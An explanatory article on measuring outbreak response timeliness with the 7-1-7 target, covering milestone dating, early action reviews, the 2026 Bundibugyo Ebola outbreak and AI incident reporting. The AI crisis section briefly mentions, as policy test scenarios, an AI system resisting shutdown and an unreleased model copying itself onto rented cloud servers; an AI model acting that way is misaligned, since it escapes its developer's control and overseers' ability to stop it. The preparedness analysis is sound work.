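# Measuring the time from detection to response: the 7-1-7 target and its use for AI crises

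## What is measured between a warning and a response

In emergency management, timeliness is how quickly people notice a hazard, report it to someone who can deal with it, and act. Analysts measure it by recording the dates of a few events, or the hours and minutes if things move fast, and calculating the time between them. Health ministries do this for disease outbreaks, and security teams do it for computer break-ins. Lawmakers in several places now require developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to report serious incidents within a set time.

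The best-known measure of this kind is 7-1-7, a target for disease outbreaks introduced in a 2021 Lancet article, *7-1-7*, by Frieden, Lee and colleagues. A country that meets it detects a suspected outbreak within 7 days of emergence, notifies a public health authority within 1 day of detection, and completes seven early response actions within 7 days of notification. A country must meet all three limits to meet the target. The World Health Organization (WHO) made 7-1-7 a target in its work programme in 2025, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study from Thailand.

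### Six dates and five intervals

A fuller timeline of an emergency has six milestones, and each one after the first closes an interval.

| Milestone | What happens | Interval that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | The hazard begins | None (this is usually time zero) |
| Detection | Some source or system first records the event | Detection interval |
| Notification | Somebody first reports the event to an authority responsible for acting on it | Notification interval |
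| Convening | The people with power to decide come together to consider the warning | Convening interval |
| Decision | They decide, which includes a recorded decision to do nothing | Deliberation interval |
| Action taking effect | The measures they chose start to work on the hazard | Implementation interval |

Decision latency is the time from when a warning reaches people with the power to act until they decide. If the authority that receives the report can also make the decision, decision latency is the sum of the convening and deliberation intervals. Often, though, someone else has to make the decision. A district health officer may receive the report when only a minister can close the schools, in which case decision latency starts on the day the warning reaches the minister. The days the warning took to get from the officer to the minister still count towards the total delay, and somebody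 should record them.

The later milestones can be dated for COVID-19. WHO's office in China learned of a series of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*). WHO's Emergency Committee first met on 22 January 2020, a convening interval of 22 days, and WHO declared an international emergency 8 days later, on 30 January. Medical Brief reported that the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up to review the episode, thought the declaration should have come at the first meeting. The panel was harsher about the implementation interval, calling February 2020 "a lost month" because the declaration had prompted so little action, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*.

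The decision latency was 22 days if the outcome of the January 22 meeting counts as a decision, and 30 days if it doesn't. It should count if the participants chose to wait and put that choice on record. Measuring only to a declaration would treat every refusal to act as a delay, even when the refusal was right. But counting refusals as decisions gives a quick, mistaken refusal a good time, so somebody has to judge the quality of the decision separately.

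Public records often combine the later intervals. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, advisers told the government in Wales on 5 October 2020 that it needed further restrictions, and its two-week "firebreak" lockdown began on 23 October. Those 18 days include the convening, deliberation and implementation intervals. The two dates alone don't show whether ministers were slow to meet, to agree or to carry out their decision, and each delay has a different remedy.

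### What a delay costs

Delay is expensive when a hazard grows by multiplying. If a count doubles every D days, then after t days it stands at

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/D)

where N0 is the count at the start and D is the doubling time. Take an outbreak with 100 infected people and a doubling time of 3 days. If the response comes a week late, it meets 100 × 2^(7/3), or about 504 people.

A week's delay allows far less growth when the doubling time is long. During the West African Ebola epidemic, case numbers in the three worst-hit countries doubled every 16 to 30 days for a time, according to *Understanding Ebola*. At that rate, 100 cases become between 118 and 135 in a week. A single time limit for all hazards will therefore be too long for some and shorter than necessary for others.

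A delay of a days in the laboratory followed by b days in committee multiplies the count by 2^(a/D) × 2^(b/D), or 2^((a+b)/D). Both intervals should therefore be timed, because a day spent waiting for ministers to meet multiplies the count by the same factor as a day spent waiting for a test result.

Real epidemics follow the curve only for a while, since people change their behaviour as the danger becomes obvious. The United Kingdom went into lockdown on 23 March 2020. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in presenting its *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or approximately 23,000. Unchecked doubling every 3 days would imply a cut of about 80%. The difference is probably due in part to the advisory restrictions the government had introduced on 16 March,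 which meant the virus was not spreading unchecked that week. The inquiry's estimate comes from modelling done in 2021 and covers deaths only up to 1 July 2020. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the inquiry did not suggest the death toll of the whole pandemic would have been lower.

### Metrics, targets and deadlines

A metric is a measured interval, or a summary of many. In *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*, Impouma, Roelens and colleagues (2020) gathered dates for 296 outbreaks between 2017 and 2019. Where the records allowed a calculation, the median time to detection was 8 days and the median time to notification was 3 days. Over the three years, the median time to detection fell from 14 days to 4, while the median time to notification rose from 1 day to 4.

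Nobody can tell from those figures whether 8 days is good. The figures also can't be compared directly with the 7-day and 1-day targets in 7-1-7. Impouma and colleagues defined detection as the day national authorities learned of the outbreak, and notification as the day the country told WHO. Both come later in the sequence of events than the 7-1-7 milestones of the same name.

A target adds a level of performance to aim for. In 2021, Frieden and colleagues saw that health agencies had timeliness metrics but no agreed idea of how fast was fast enough. They modeled their target on the 90-90-90 campaign goal for HIV, under which 90% of infected people would know their status, 90% of those diagnosed would get sustained treatment, and 90% of those treated would have undetectable levels of virus. They thought politicians and voters would pay for progress they could count. A country that misses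 such a target is supposed to find out what caused the delay and fix it, and faces no penalty.

A deadline is a legal time limit, and missing it can bring a penalty. For AI, the duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. The difference between a target and a deadline affects the dates people record. An official who expects a review has some reason to record honestly when things went wrong, while a company that expects a fine has a reason to argue that the clock started later.

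### Ready on paper

Before 7-1-7, assessments of a country's readiness usually measured its capacity, such as its plans, staff, laboratories and legal powers. A measure of performance records what people did in a real event and how fast they did it.

Two capacity scores dominated before the pandemic. The Joint External Evaluation (JEE) is a voluntary assessment of 19 technical areas, which national governments carry out with WHO's support and outside validation. It is meant to let a country track its own progress, though politicians have also used it to compare countries. The Global Health Security Index, produced by two American organisations and The Economist's research arm, ranks 195 countries using 140 questions.

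The index ranked the United States and the United Kingdom highest in October 2019, but both then did "spectacularly badly" against covid-19, according to *Explaining covid-19 performance*, an analysis in the BMJ. A good score may have done harm. The UK inquiry found that all four of the country's governments underestimated the threat in early 2020, relying in part on misleading assurances that the UK was properly prepared.

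Haider and colleagues tested both scores against the early pandemic. Neither score predicted well how soon a country would find its first case. Exposure to air travel from China explained most of the timing, regardless of preparedness. The scores also didn't predict deaths per million up to July 2020. The raw correlations were weak, and countries with higher scores recorded somewhat more deaths.

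In *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found that higher JEE scores in 91 countries were associated with fewer deaths from ordinary communicable diseases in 2019, after adjustment for age, wealth and other differences. Higher scores were not associated with fewer COVID-19 deaths at 3, 6 or 12 months into the pandemic. The score therefore reflected a real capacity, but one that was not enough for a pandemic. Two of the explanations they offer concern timing. JEE assessors check that policies and systems exist, which is easier than checking whether anyone can run them at the speed and scale a pandemic demands. Also, public health agencies decide on control measures in a small outbreak, but political leaders took over those decisions in the pandemic.

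Later studies have found more support for the scores. Countries with better laboratories and records also count their deaths more completely, which makes their death rates look worse by comparison. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for this and for the age of populations. After these corrections, a 10% higher score on the index went with a COVID-19 death rate about 10% lower at 300 days, though the margin of error included no effect. The makers of the GHS Index also conclude from such corrections that higher scores go with lower mortality, but they concede that 62 countries had lower comparative mortality than the United States, which scored highest.

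Capacity scores therefore seem to have some value, despite the early verdict that they were worthless. But a good score is not sufficient, because a country with the right plans and laboratories may not use them in time. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) quotes the Independent Panel's call for measures closer to real stress, including "the points at which coordination structures and decision-making may fail". Performance measures need events, which is a significant weakness for rare disasters. An assessor can score a laboratory in any year, but a country with no outbreaks has no response times to measure.

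### The undated decision

An AI crisis mechanism is an arrangement for getting a warning about an AI hazard to people with the power to act, who then decide what to do. An article in The Strategist, an Australian security-policy outlet, defines an AI crisis as any threat to public safety or national security in which a frontier system (one of the most capable AI systems of its day) plays a part. Its examples include large-scale cyberattacks and systems that replicate themselves while resisting shutdown.

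China has such a mechanism, at least in outline. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the emergencies the state should prepare for. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a four-stage response system that China already used for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents, and that TC260, a Chinese standards body, has since adopted for AI. Elsewhere, the parts of such a mechanism are mostly proposals. Chatham House, a London policy institute, recommended in March 2026 that governments prepare emergency powers that take effect under pre-defined conditions, along with back-channels between states and rapid-response teams of technical experts.

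Mengesha and colleagues describe a scenario for testing a mechanism, in which an unreleased AI model copies itself out of its developer's control and onto rented cloud servers. Who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom should that agency consult, and what legal power would let it stop the model? These questions follow the timeline from detection to decision, and the new reporting laws deal mainly with the early part. Mengesha and colleagues argue that each of those laws presupposes a recipient able to trace, contain and repair what a company reports. In a small pilot, they rated 13 government capabilities and judged that all but one would usually require specific preparation in advance. They treat this result as tentative because each item had at most two raters.

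Copying 7-1-7 unchanged would not fill this gap, because it does not time the decision separately. Its last 7 days run from notification to the completion of the early response actions, and any decision falls within that period. For most outbreaks this does little harm. A local health team can investigate a suspected case of Lassa fever without waiting for a cabinet meeting. In 33 of the 41 public health events that Bochner and colleagues reviewed, responders completed a first action within a day of notification.

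Delays arise when someone higher up has to agree before a response can begin. *Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states* found delays of about two weeks from the first case's symptoms to the response in 29 of 67 outbreaks. Some of these appeared to come from waiting for laboratory confirmation before declaring an outbreak, and one, in the Central African Republic in 2011, from securing a government declaration. In the extreme case of the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the legal conditions for an international emergency were in place by March, but WHO did not declare one until August, according to *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*.

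An AI emergency is more likely to resemble that kind of event than a routine outbreak, since few officials have standing authority to shut down a company's servers. It may also leave much less time. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a humanitarian responder, suggests that a malfunction could spread through connected networks in minutes, and asks who would decide that it had become an international emergency. Some warnings may never reach the people who make that decision. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI incidents against criteria for passing a warning up to international level. Five qualified, two called for a lesser alert, and three dropped out. One of those three was a case of people failing to escalate a credible warning, and a warning that stops there has no decision date to measure.

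## How the 7-1-7 outbreak target works

To score an outbreak against 7-1-7, health officials need the dates of emergence, detection and notification, and a date for each of the seven early response actions. Bochner and colleagues write these as t0, td, tn and tr1 to tr7. An outbreak meets the target if

td − t0 ≤ 7 days

tn − td ≤ 1 day

max(tr1, …, tr7) − tn ≤ 7 days

where max means the latest of the seven dates.

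An outbreak has to meet all three limits, so one that officials handle faster overall can fail while a slower one passes. Suppose officials find an outbreak on day 8, report it the same day and finish the early response on day 9. It fails because detection took more than 7 days. If they instead find it on day 7, report it on day 8 and finish on day 15, it passes. A single 15-day limit on the total would avoid this, but a quick response could then hide slow detection, and officials use the target mainly to find out which stage needs work.

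### What each date means

The 7-1-7 timeline starts when an outbreak or other health event emerges. Resolve to Save Lives, the nonprofit that proposed 7-1-7, hosts the 7-1-7 Alliance, a partnership that helps countries use the target. The Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit* has three rules for dating emergence. For a disease that isn't normally present, it is the day the first known patient, or the first patient with a link to the outbreak, developed symptoms. For a disease that is always present, it is the day cases rose above a threshold that officials had set in advance. For other events, such as a chemical poisoning, it is the day the event first met the country's criteria for reporting. Officials often don't know the date until they investigate, and they revise it if they find an earlier case.

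The detection date is the day anyone first recorded the event in any system, such as a nurse's log book, a laboratory request form, a hotline operator's note or an alert from software that scans the news. Recording a suspicion is usually enough, since laboratory confirmation is one of the response actions.

The notification date is the day somebody first reported the event to a public health authority responsible for acting on it, usually the city or district health office. If several levels of government have to act, the earliest report counts. The report can also come from a higher level, as when a national office spots an outbreak and tells the district. A government's report to WHO is separate and normally comes later.

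Officials subtract calendar dates, so 1 August to 3 August is 2 days. A clinic that records a case early on Monday and reports it late on Tuesday, almost 48 hours later, therefore still meets the 1-day limit. It is also easy to count the first day by mistake. A presentation by Cambodia's health ministry in The Global Fund's *Preventing the next pandemic* (2023) lists a response from 22 to 24 February as 3 days, when subtraction gives 2.

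The rules have changed slightly since 2021. Frieden and colleagues originally wanted officials to report an outbreak and begin responding within the target's one-day window. The current target requires only the report in that window. Bochner and colleagues kept a similar requirement as an extra measure. It calls for responders to start at least one action within a day of notification, but the Alliance treats it as optional.

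### Scoring an invented outbreak

Suppose cholera appears in a district that doesn't normally have it. The first patient falls ill on 3 March. On 9 March a nurse writes "suspected cholera" in a clinic's log book, and on 10 March the clinic phones the district health office. The district then takes the seven early response actions on these dates:

| Early response action | Date | Days after notification |
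|---|---|---|
| Start an investigation, or send an investigation or response team | 11 March | 1 |
| Analyse the outbreak's burden, severity and risk factors, and make a first risk assessment | 13 March | 3 |
| Confirm the cause in a laboratory | 19 March | 9 |
| Start appropriate treatment and infection control in health facilities | 10 March | 0 |
| Start appropriate countermeasures in affected communities | 14 March | 4 |
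| Start appropriate communication about the risk, or work with the community | 12 March | 2 |
| Establish a coordination mechanism | 11 March | 1 |

The detection interval is 6 days, from 3 March to 9 March, which passes. The notification interval is 1 day, which also passes. The last action came on 19 March, so the response interval is 9 days, and the outbreak misses the target by 2 days. The laboratory alone caused the failure, because the district had finished everything else by 14 March. If investigators later find a patient who fell ill on 28 February, the detection interval becomes 9 days and fails as well.

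Four of the seven actions only have to begin within the limit. A vaccination campaign that starts on 5 May and ends on 15 May should therefore be recorded as 5 May. The Alliance's toolkit uses these dates in its example but records 15 May, which contradicts the rule and is presumably a mistake. Anyone who follows the example will record some responses as slower than they were.

Some outbreaks don't need all seven actions. A low-risk event, for instance, may not need a public warning. Officials then enter "N/A" for that action and use the latest of the remaining dates. They shouldn't leave the field blank, because a blank means the action applied but nobody recorded its date.

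The latest date decides the result, so one missed action can delay it even when the others were fast. Cambodia had two human cases of H5N1 bird flu in neighbouring provinces in October 2023. The human health, animal health and environment agencies each responded within 2 days, according to the ministry's presentation. But they held no joint coordination meeting until a review afterwards, and the ministry dated the end of the early response to 3 November, more than three weeks after notification. Measuring only the time to the first action would not have shown this delay.

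### Where the numbers came from

Resolve to Save Lives based the three limits on how fast countries had been in the past, what existing rules required, and how quickly diseases develop. *Why 7-1-7?* (2023), the 7-1-7 Alliance's short summary of the evidence, gives the sources for each number.

The 7-day detection target is based partly on the incubation period, the time between infection and first symptoms. This is 7 days or less for most of the priority diseases in WHO's surveillance guidelines for Africa. The reasoning is presumably that people infected by the first patient will start to fall ill about a week later, so officials who detect the outbreak by then may be able to respond before the next round of cases.

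The seven-day target for detection is close to past performance. In a study of 296 African outbreaks by Impouma and colleagues, the median time to detection was 8 days, though only 184 outbreaks had the dates needed to calculate it. The improvement from 8 days to 7 is probably even smaller than it looks, because the study used a later date for detection than 7-1-7 does. A separate review of nine countries found medians between 1 and 8 days.

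The 1 day in 7-1-7 usually covers a report from a clinic to a district office. Under the African surveillance guidelines, a health facility that suspects an immediately reportable disease must tell the next level of the health system within 24 hours. That rule is a closer precedent than the one usually used to explain the 1 day, which comes from the International Health Regulations. Those regulations bind WHO's member states and give a government 24 hours to notify WHO of a potential international emergency. The 3-day median for notification in the 296 outbreaks also concerns reports to WHO. A review of 33 outbreaks in Nigeria is more relevant, and it found a median of 1 day to notify public health authorities.

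There is less evidence for the last 7 days. The 7-1-7 Alliance acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that researchers had published less about response times than about detection and notification. In the Nigerian outbreaks, the median time to start the first response actions was 5 days, but 7-1-7 also requires a laboratory result and a risk assessment. The African guidelines' call for action within 48 hours of notification also concerns the start of a response. So the 7 days were largely a judgment about what would be ambitious yet achievable. In a later review, Bochner and colleagues found a median of 8 days to complete all the applicable actions, which suggests the judgment was reasonable.

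The target is stricter than 90-90-90, the HIV goal it was modeled on. The HIV goal allowed for one failure in ten at each stage, so a country could meet it if 73% of people with HIV had undetectable levels of virus (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Frieden and colleagues set their limits for every suspected outbreak, with no allowance for failures. A country with many outbreaks is unlikely to achieve that, and in practice countries report the share of outbreaks that meet the limits.

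Nearly all of this evidence concerns what health systems can achieve. It shows that they can realistically detect most outbreaks within a week, but it can't show that an outbreak detected on day 7 does much less harm than one detected on day 10.

### What happens in an early action review

The three intervals show where the time went, but not why. To find the reasons, officials hold an early action review, which WHO introduced in August 2023. It is for outbreaks of any size, and officials should hold it during the response if possible. For later stages, WHO has the intra-action review, held during a response that lasts more than 90 days, and the after action review, held within three months of the end of a large response.

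Uganda held an early action review on 8 and 9 July 2026, during an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola with no licensed vaccine. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38 of the 74 participants came from the health ministry and the rest from partner organisations. They split into nine groups, one for each part of the response, such as surveillance, laboratories or logistics. Each group had a trained facilitator and a note-taker.

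Most reviews can be much smaller. The Alliance advises that the people who investigated the outbreak first work out the dates and briefly note why they chose each one. They then present the results to a wider group in about 10 minutes, often at a regular meeting. The wider group matters because investigators rarely control the money or staff needed to fix what went wrong. Nigeria asks its response teams for the dates within two days of deployment and again within seven, so that officials can still change the response. Uganda's review came about eight weeks in, which was late for making such changes.

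Uganda met all three limits, with intervals of 6, 0 and 2 days. Its groups dated emergence to 8 May, when the earliest confirmed case crossed the border from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A community leader alerted a senior health official on 14 May, and this alert counted as both detection and notification. Responders completed the last early action on 16 May.

The participants then looked for bottlenecks, the review's term for causes of delay, and found many despite the good score. One border post did no routine screening after 6 p.m. Health workers had been slow to suspect Ebola because patients lacked the classic bleeding symptoms, and a member of parliament had been late in passing on an early warning.

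A useful bottleneck is specific enough to act on and describes a fault in the system without blaming a person. The Alliance gives "lab transportation" as an example that is too vague, and "lack of fuel for the vehicles at the clinic" as a better one. Asking "why?" up to five times can turn a vague bottleneck into a usable one. In another Alliance example, samples reached a laboratory late because the clinic had no cold packs to ship them in. Nobody had restocked the packs because nobody had ordered more, and nobody had ordered more because no one was monitoring the supply. No one was monitoring it because there were no written procedures for doing so. The group should stop there, because somebody can write the procedures. Participants also record enablers, the things that saved time, so that other districts can copy them.

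Next, the group agrees on fixes. Officials can carry out the immediate ones with the money and staff they already have. Longer-term ones need new funding or another ministry's help and go into the national health security plan. For the border post in Uganda, the immediate fix was to install prefabricated screening units, and the longer-term fix was to provide permanent buildings and staff. Each fix should have a responsible authority, a start date and an end date. Under the Alliance's guidance, "Train Emergency Operations Center staff" does not meet this standard, but a three-day course on emergency protocols for five of the centre's staff would.

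A coordination team records each fix in a tracker with a status, such as "in progress", "stuck" or "completed". It reports on the fixes at the regular meetings where officials review new outbreaks, so people who may be able to help hear about stalled fixes again. The team can also calculate the proportion of fixes completed to check whether the reviews lead to changes.

Follow-up depends on having dates to check, but 11 of the 18 immediate fixes on Uganda's list had the timeline "immediate and continuous". Refresher training for health workers may well need to be continuous, but without due dates, people at a follow-up meeting can't tell whether it is late.

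Fixes can be very simple. After a measles case in the United States, a local health department reviewed why it had waited several days for a list of the patient's fellow air passengers, and learned that it had the wrong phone number for the airport. Someone found the right number, and when a person with mpox flew in later, the list arrived within a day.

### One target for every disease

A single set of time limits can look arbitrary because diseases differ so much in how they first appear. Among the African outbreaks, the median time to detection was 2 days for food- and waterborne diseases and 28 days for vaccine-preventable diseases. Impouma and colleagues attribute part of this gap to how outbreaks are defined. One confirmed case of cholera counts as an outbreak, but most vaccine-preventable diseases require several cases over a period of time. In the review by Bochner and colleagues,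 none of the 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable disease met the full target, compared with 6 of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever.

The limits can also be too generous. Thai law requires health workers to report 13 dangerous diseases, including plague and Ebola, within 3 hours and to investigate them within 12, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. A hospital could report a case of plague 20 hours after the legal limit and still meet the 7-1-7 target for notification. Officials interviewed for the paper found 7-1-7 useful but said the lack of guidelines for particular diseases made it harder to apply. In Cambodia, the programmes for malaria and for vaccine-preventable diseases were still using their own metrics instead of 7-1-7 at the end of 2023.

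Two WHO officials who worked on the review guidance, Stella Chungong and Landry Ndriko Mayigane, accept that poorer countries may struggle to meet the target (Research Outreach, *Early Action Review*, 2024). Remote areas may have no reliable laboratory nearby, and health workers may hold back a report for fear of raising a false alarm.

The Alliance replies that it chose a single target to make assessment simple and comparable. It argues that the limits are achievable for most infectious diseases. For the few where detection within 7 days is rarely possible, officials can still use the measurement to find and shorten delays. The Alliance also suggests grouping results by type of disease. It recommends the target only for infectious diseases, though it thinks its principles apply to other public health events.

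This is a good answer as long as countries use the target to learn. Missing an unrealistic limit for measles does a health ministry little harm if the only consequence is a meeting about what caused the delay. It is a weaker answer when people use the results to judge performance, which the Alliance also encourages. A country with many measles outbreaks will look worse than one with many outbreaks of food poisoning, even if its officials are equally quick. Grouping outbreaks by disease would make the comparison fairer, but a country with a dozen outbreaks a year would have very few in each group.

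The reply also does little to address limits that are too loose. The sensible course for those is to follow Thailand, which keeps stricter legal limits for the most dangerous diseases and uses 7-1-7 alongside them.

### Adoption and the 24-hour goal

The first trials took place in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria, Uganda and four parts of the United States. WHO's African office put the target in its strategy for 2022–2030, and WHO as a whole made it an indicator in its programme of work for 2025–2028. The Pandemic Fund, which gives countries grants for pandemic preparedness, also uses 7-1-7 to track its results. It counts the countries that have applied the approach, so a country can be included without detecting outbreaks any faster.

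There is no firm count of the countries using 7-1-7. The Thai study, published in February 2026, put membership of the Alliance at around 20 countries. Global Health NOW (2026) reported in May that dozens of communities, countries and institutions, including the World Bank, had adopted the target. Both figures can be right because a country can use 7-1-7 without joining the Alliance, and many of the adopters aren't countries. Adopters also vary in how much they use the target. Thailand has applied it to 1,435 events nationwide, while others began with a handful of past outbreaks. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* covers South Sudan, where the animal health sector also uses it.

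In October 2026 WHO announced a much more ambitious goal for detection. By 2030, every country should be able to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours of their appearance (allAfrica, *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks*, 2026). The goal is part of a five-year strategy for WHO's Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence, which the German government helped set up in 2021. More than 125 countries already use one of the Hub's main tools, an AI system that scans thousands of public sources every day for signs of an outbreak. WHO says reaching the goal will take sustained investment.

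Whether 24 hours is realistic depends on when the clock starts, and the announcement doesn't define "appearance". If it means the first patient's symptoms, as it does for a new disease under 7-1-7, the goal looks unrealistic for many outbreaks. The Alliance counts a 2021 Nipah virus outbreak in the Indian state of Kerala among its successes. A 12-year-old boy's family took him to a clinic on 29 August, the day his fever began, in a district that had dealt with Nipah before. Doctors didn't suspect the virus until 3 September, when he had developed more serious symptoms. Those 5 days met the 7-day limit for detection under 7-1-7 but would have missed the 24-hour goal.

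If "appearance" means the first sign of trouble in a news report or a clinic's records, 24 hours is much more plausible, because software can search those sources continuously. But the measured time would then exclude the days before anyone wrote anything down, which in Kerala made up the whole detection interval. The 24-hour goal is also worded in terms of what countries can do, whereas 7-1-7 measures what they did in a particular outbreak. Until WHO settles the definition, a country could report progress towards the 24-hour goal without finding any outbreak sooner. The 7-day limit remains in WHO's programme of work until 2028.

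## Setting the start of the clock when a hazard builds up gradually

Officials may still be revising an outbreak's start date months after they detect the outbreak, as they interview patients, search old clinic records and compare the genes of virus samples. Each revision also changes the measured time to detection. Some hazards, such as a slow rise in malaria or a harm spread thinly among millions of chatbot users, have no first case to find.

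### Three rules and how to dispute them

All three 7-1-7 rules for dating emergence leave room for disagreement. Before the target existed, the systematic review *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* used the same two starting points, one for diseases that are always present and one for those that aren't.

For a disease that isn't normally present, the clock starts when the first known patient develops symptoms. Thorough investigators find earlier patients than hasty ones do, so their country records a longer detection interval. The first patient may also have fallen ill abroad, where the country's clinics could not have found them.

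For a disease that is always present, the clock starts when cases pass a threshold, so the start date depends on who set the threshold, how they set it, and how often officials count cases. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Milestone Dates Reference Guide* (2024) gives the example of a district whose malaria cases pass an alert level of 50 per 100,000 people in week 32 of the year. The date of emergence is the last day of that week, because the district totals its cases weekly. By the same reasoning, a district that totals them monthly would use the last day of the month. Counting less often therefore delays the response without lengthening the detection interval.

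For other events, the clock starts when the event first meets the country's criteria for reporting. The Alliance gives the example of a contaminated food product, where it starts the clock at the first symptoms in anyone exposed to the product. But one person with a stomach ache may not meet any reporting criteria, so the rule and the example can give different dates. The contamination itself began earlier, perhaps in a factory. With food poisoning, the gap between contamination and the start of the clock is probably a few days, but lead in a water supply could harm people for years before the event met the criteria for reporting.

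According to the 7-1-7 Alliance, the African surveillance guidelines, which 7-1-7 drew on, let officials start the clock either when the first patient fell ill or when an unusual cluster of cases appeared. In a slow outbreak, those two dates could be weeks apart.

### When did the 2026 Ebola epidemic begin?

On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri province in the northeastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Four health workers there had died within four days. A response team investigated on 13 May, and a laboratory in the capital, Kinshasa, then identified Bundibugyo virus. The government declared an outbreak on 15 May. By 2 December the country had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the virus was still spreading in 44 health zones.

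In its first notice on the outbreak, WHO (2026) identified the earliest known patient as a health worker. It said the symptoms began on 24 April in one passage and 25 April in another, which puts the alert on 5 May 10 or 11 days later. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) gives 24 April as the day a nurse died in Bunia, the provincial capital. If this was the same person, the symptoms began earlier and the interval is longer. WHO also described a "four-week" gap between the first symptoms and laboratory confirmation, but the dates it gave for them, 25 April and 14 May, are 19 days apart. Errors of a day or two are easy to make in an emergency, but they can determine whether an outbreak meets a 7-day limit.

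The Congolese Red Cross reported on 16 May that a series of deaths, with symptoms including high fever, vomiting and nosebleeds, had caused widespread fear in Mongbwalu since 30 March, according to allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026). Counting from this earlier date, detection took 36 days. Nobody has confirmed that Bundibugyo virus caused these deaths. If it did, the outbreak started before 30 March, because people fall ill before they die.

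The evidence for a start in February comes from modelling and genetics. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026), Mooring, Koval and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) simulated outbreaks. Each simulation began with a spillover, in which one person caught the virus from an animal, and that person then infected a random number of others. The team kept 500 simulations in which the first death came by 24 April and total deaths reached an assumed number by 24 May, then looked at when those outbreaks had begun.

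The estimated date of spillover depended on the assumed number of deaths, which was very uncertain. By 24 May, the Congolese authorities had reported 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected deaths. With 50 assumed deaths, the median date was 19 February, and half of the simulated dates fell between 1 February and 8 March. The median was 8 February with 100 deaths and 29 January with 200. Mooring and colleagues call a spillover in mid to late February plausible, which fits only the assumption of 50 deaths.

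If mid to late February means 15 to 28 February, detection took 66 to 79 days. The 7-1-7 clock starts later, when symptoms appear, which is 2 to 21 days after infection with Bundibugyo virus. A person infected on 19 February would have fallen ill between 21 February and 12 March, 54 to 73 days before detection.

Genetic evidence took longer to point to a date. At a meeting on 22 May, scientists noted that the available genomes did not yet show when the virus began circulating. *Emergency Scientific Consultation* (2026), the meeting summary published by the French research agency ANRS MIE, adds that nobody can be certain of the spillover date without knowing which animal carries the virus. On 10 August, WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Janabi, told reporters that sequencing indicated a start in February. He said health workers had mistaken some early cases for malaria and typhoid,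 according to ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). If the outbreak started in February, detection came 66 to 93 days later.

### The detection date is arguable too

All these intervals end on 5 May, when the alert reached WHO. But 7-1-7 defines detection as the first record of the event by anyone, and a report to WHO is a separate step. Someone in Mongbwalu presumably recorded the event before that alert, which would make the intervals to detection shorter.

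A news story carried by the radio station KAFE cites Africa CDC, the continent's public health agency, as saying that local health workers sent samples to Kinshasa after another person fell ill on 26 April. A laboratory request form for suspected Ebola would count as detection, even though the first tests were negative because they looked for a different species of the virus. If someone filled in such a form on 26 April, detection took only a day or two from the first known patient, and the outbreak met the 7-day limit. However, Bhadelia and colleagues date the first samples to 5 May, so someone would have to find the form to settle which date is right.

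Detection could also have come much earlier. Bhadelia and colleagues run BEACON, a Boston University programme that watches media and official reports for signs of outbreaks. Between 9 March and 22 April it picked up four reports of Ebola-like illness in the wider region. The earliest was a suspected case in North Kivu, the province next to Ituri. The Congolese health ministry acknowledged the case the same evening, but no test result became public. For the other three reports, from Kasaï province, Burundi and South Sudan, initial tests were negative and no cause was publicly confirmed.

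Bhadelia and colleagues don't claim that any of the four belonged to the epidemic, and the one in Kasaï was far away. But if the North Kivu patient did have Bundibugyo virus, detection would have come on 9 March, 9 to 22 days after a start in mid to late February. The longest delay would have been in the response, since laboratory confirmation took another 67 days. A review would then focus on what officials do after a negative test, rather than on getting nurses to suspect Ebola.

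A clinic may well have recorded the patients whom health workers mistook for malaria cases. The 7-1-7 Alliance counts a record of a suspicion as detection, but a record of a wrong diagnosis presumably doesn't qualify. In its example of a measles outbreak, cases occur for three weeks before an analyst notices a newspaper story about them, and the date of detection is the day the analyst records it. A misdiagnosed patient can therefore make the date of emergence earlier without changing the date of detection.

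| Start of the clock | To 26 April (possible first samples) | To 5 May (alert to WHO) | To 15 May (confirmation and declaration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known patient, 24–25 April | 1–2 days | 10–11 days | 20–21 days |
| Reported deaths, 30 March | 27 days | 36 days | 46 days |
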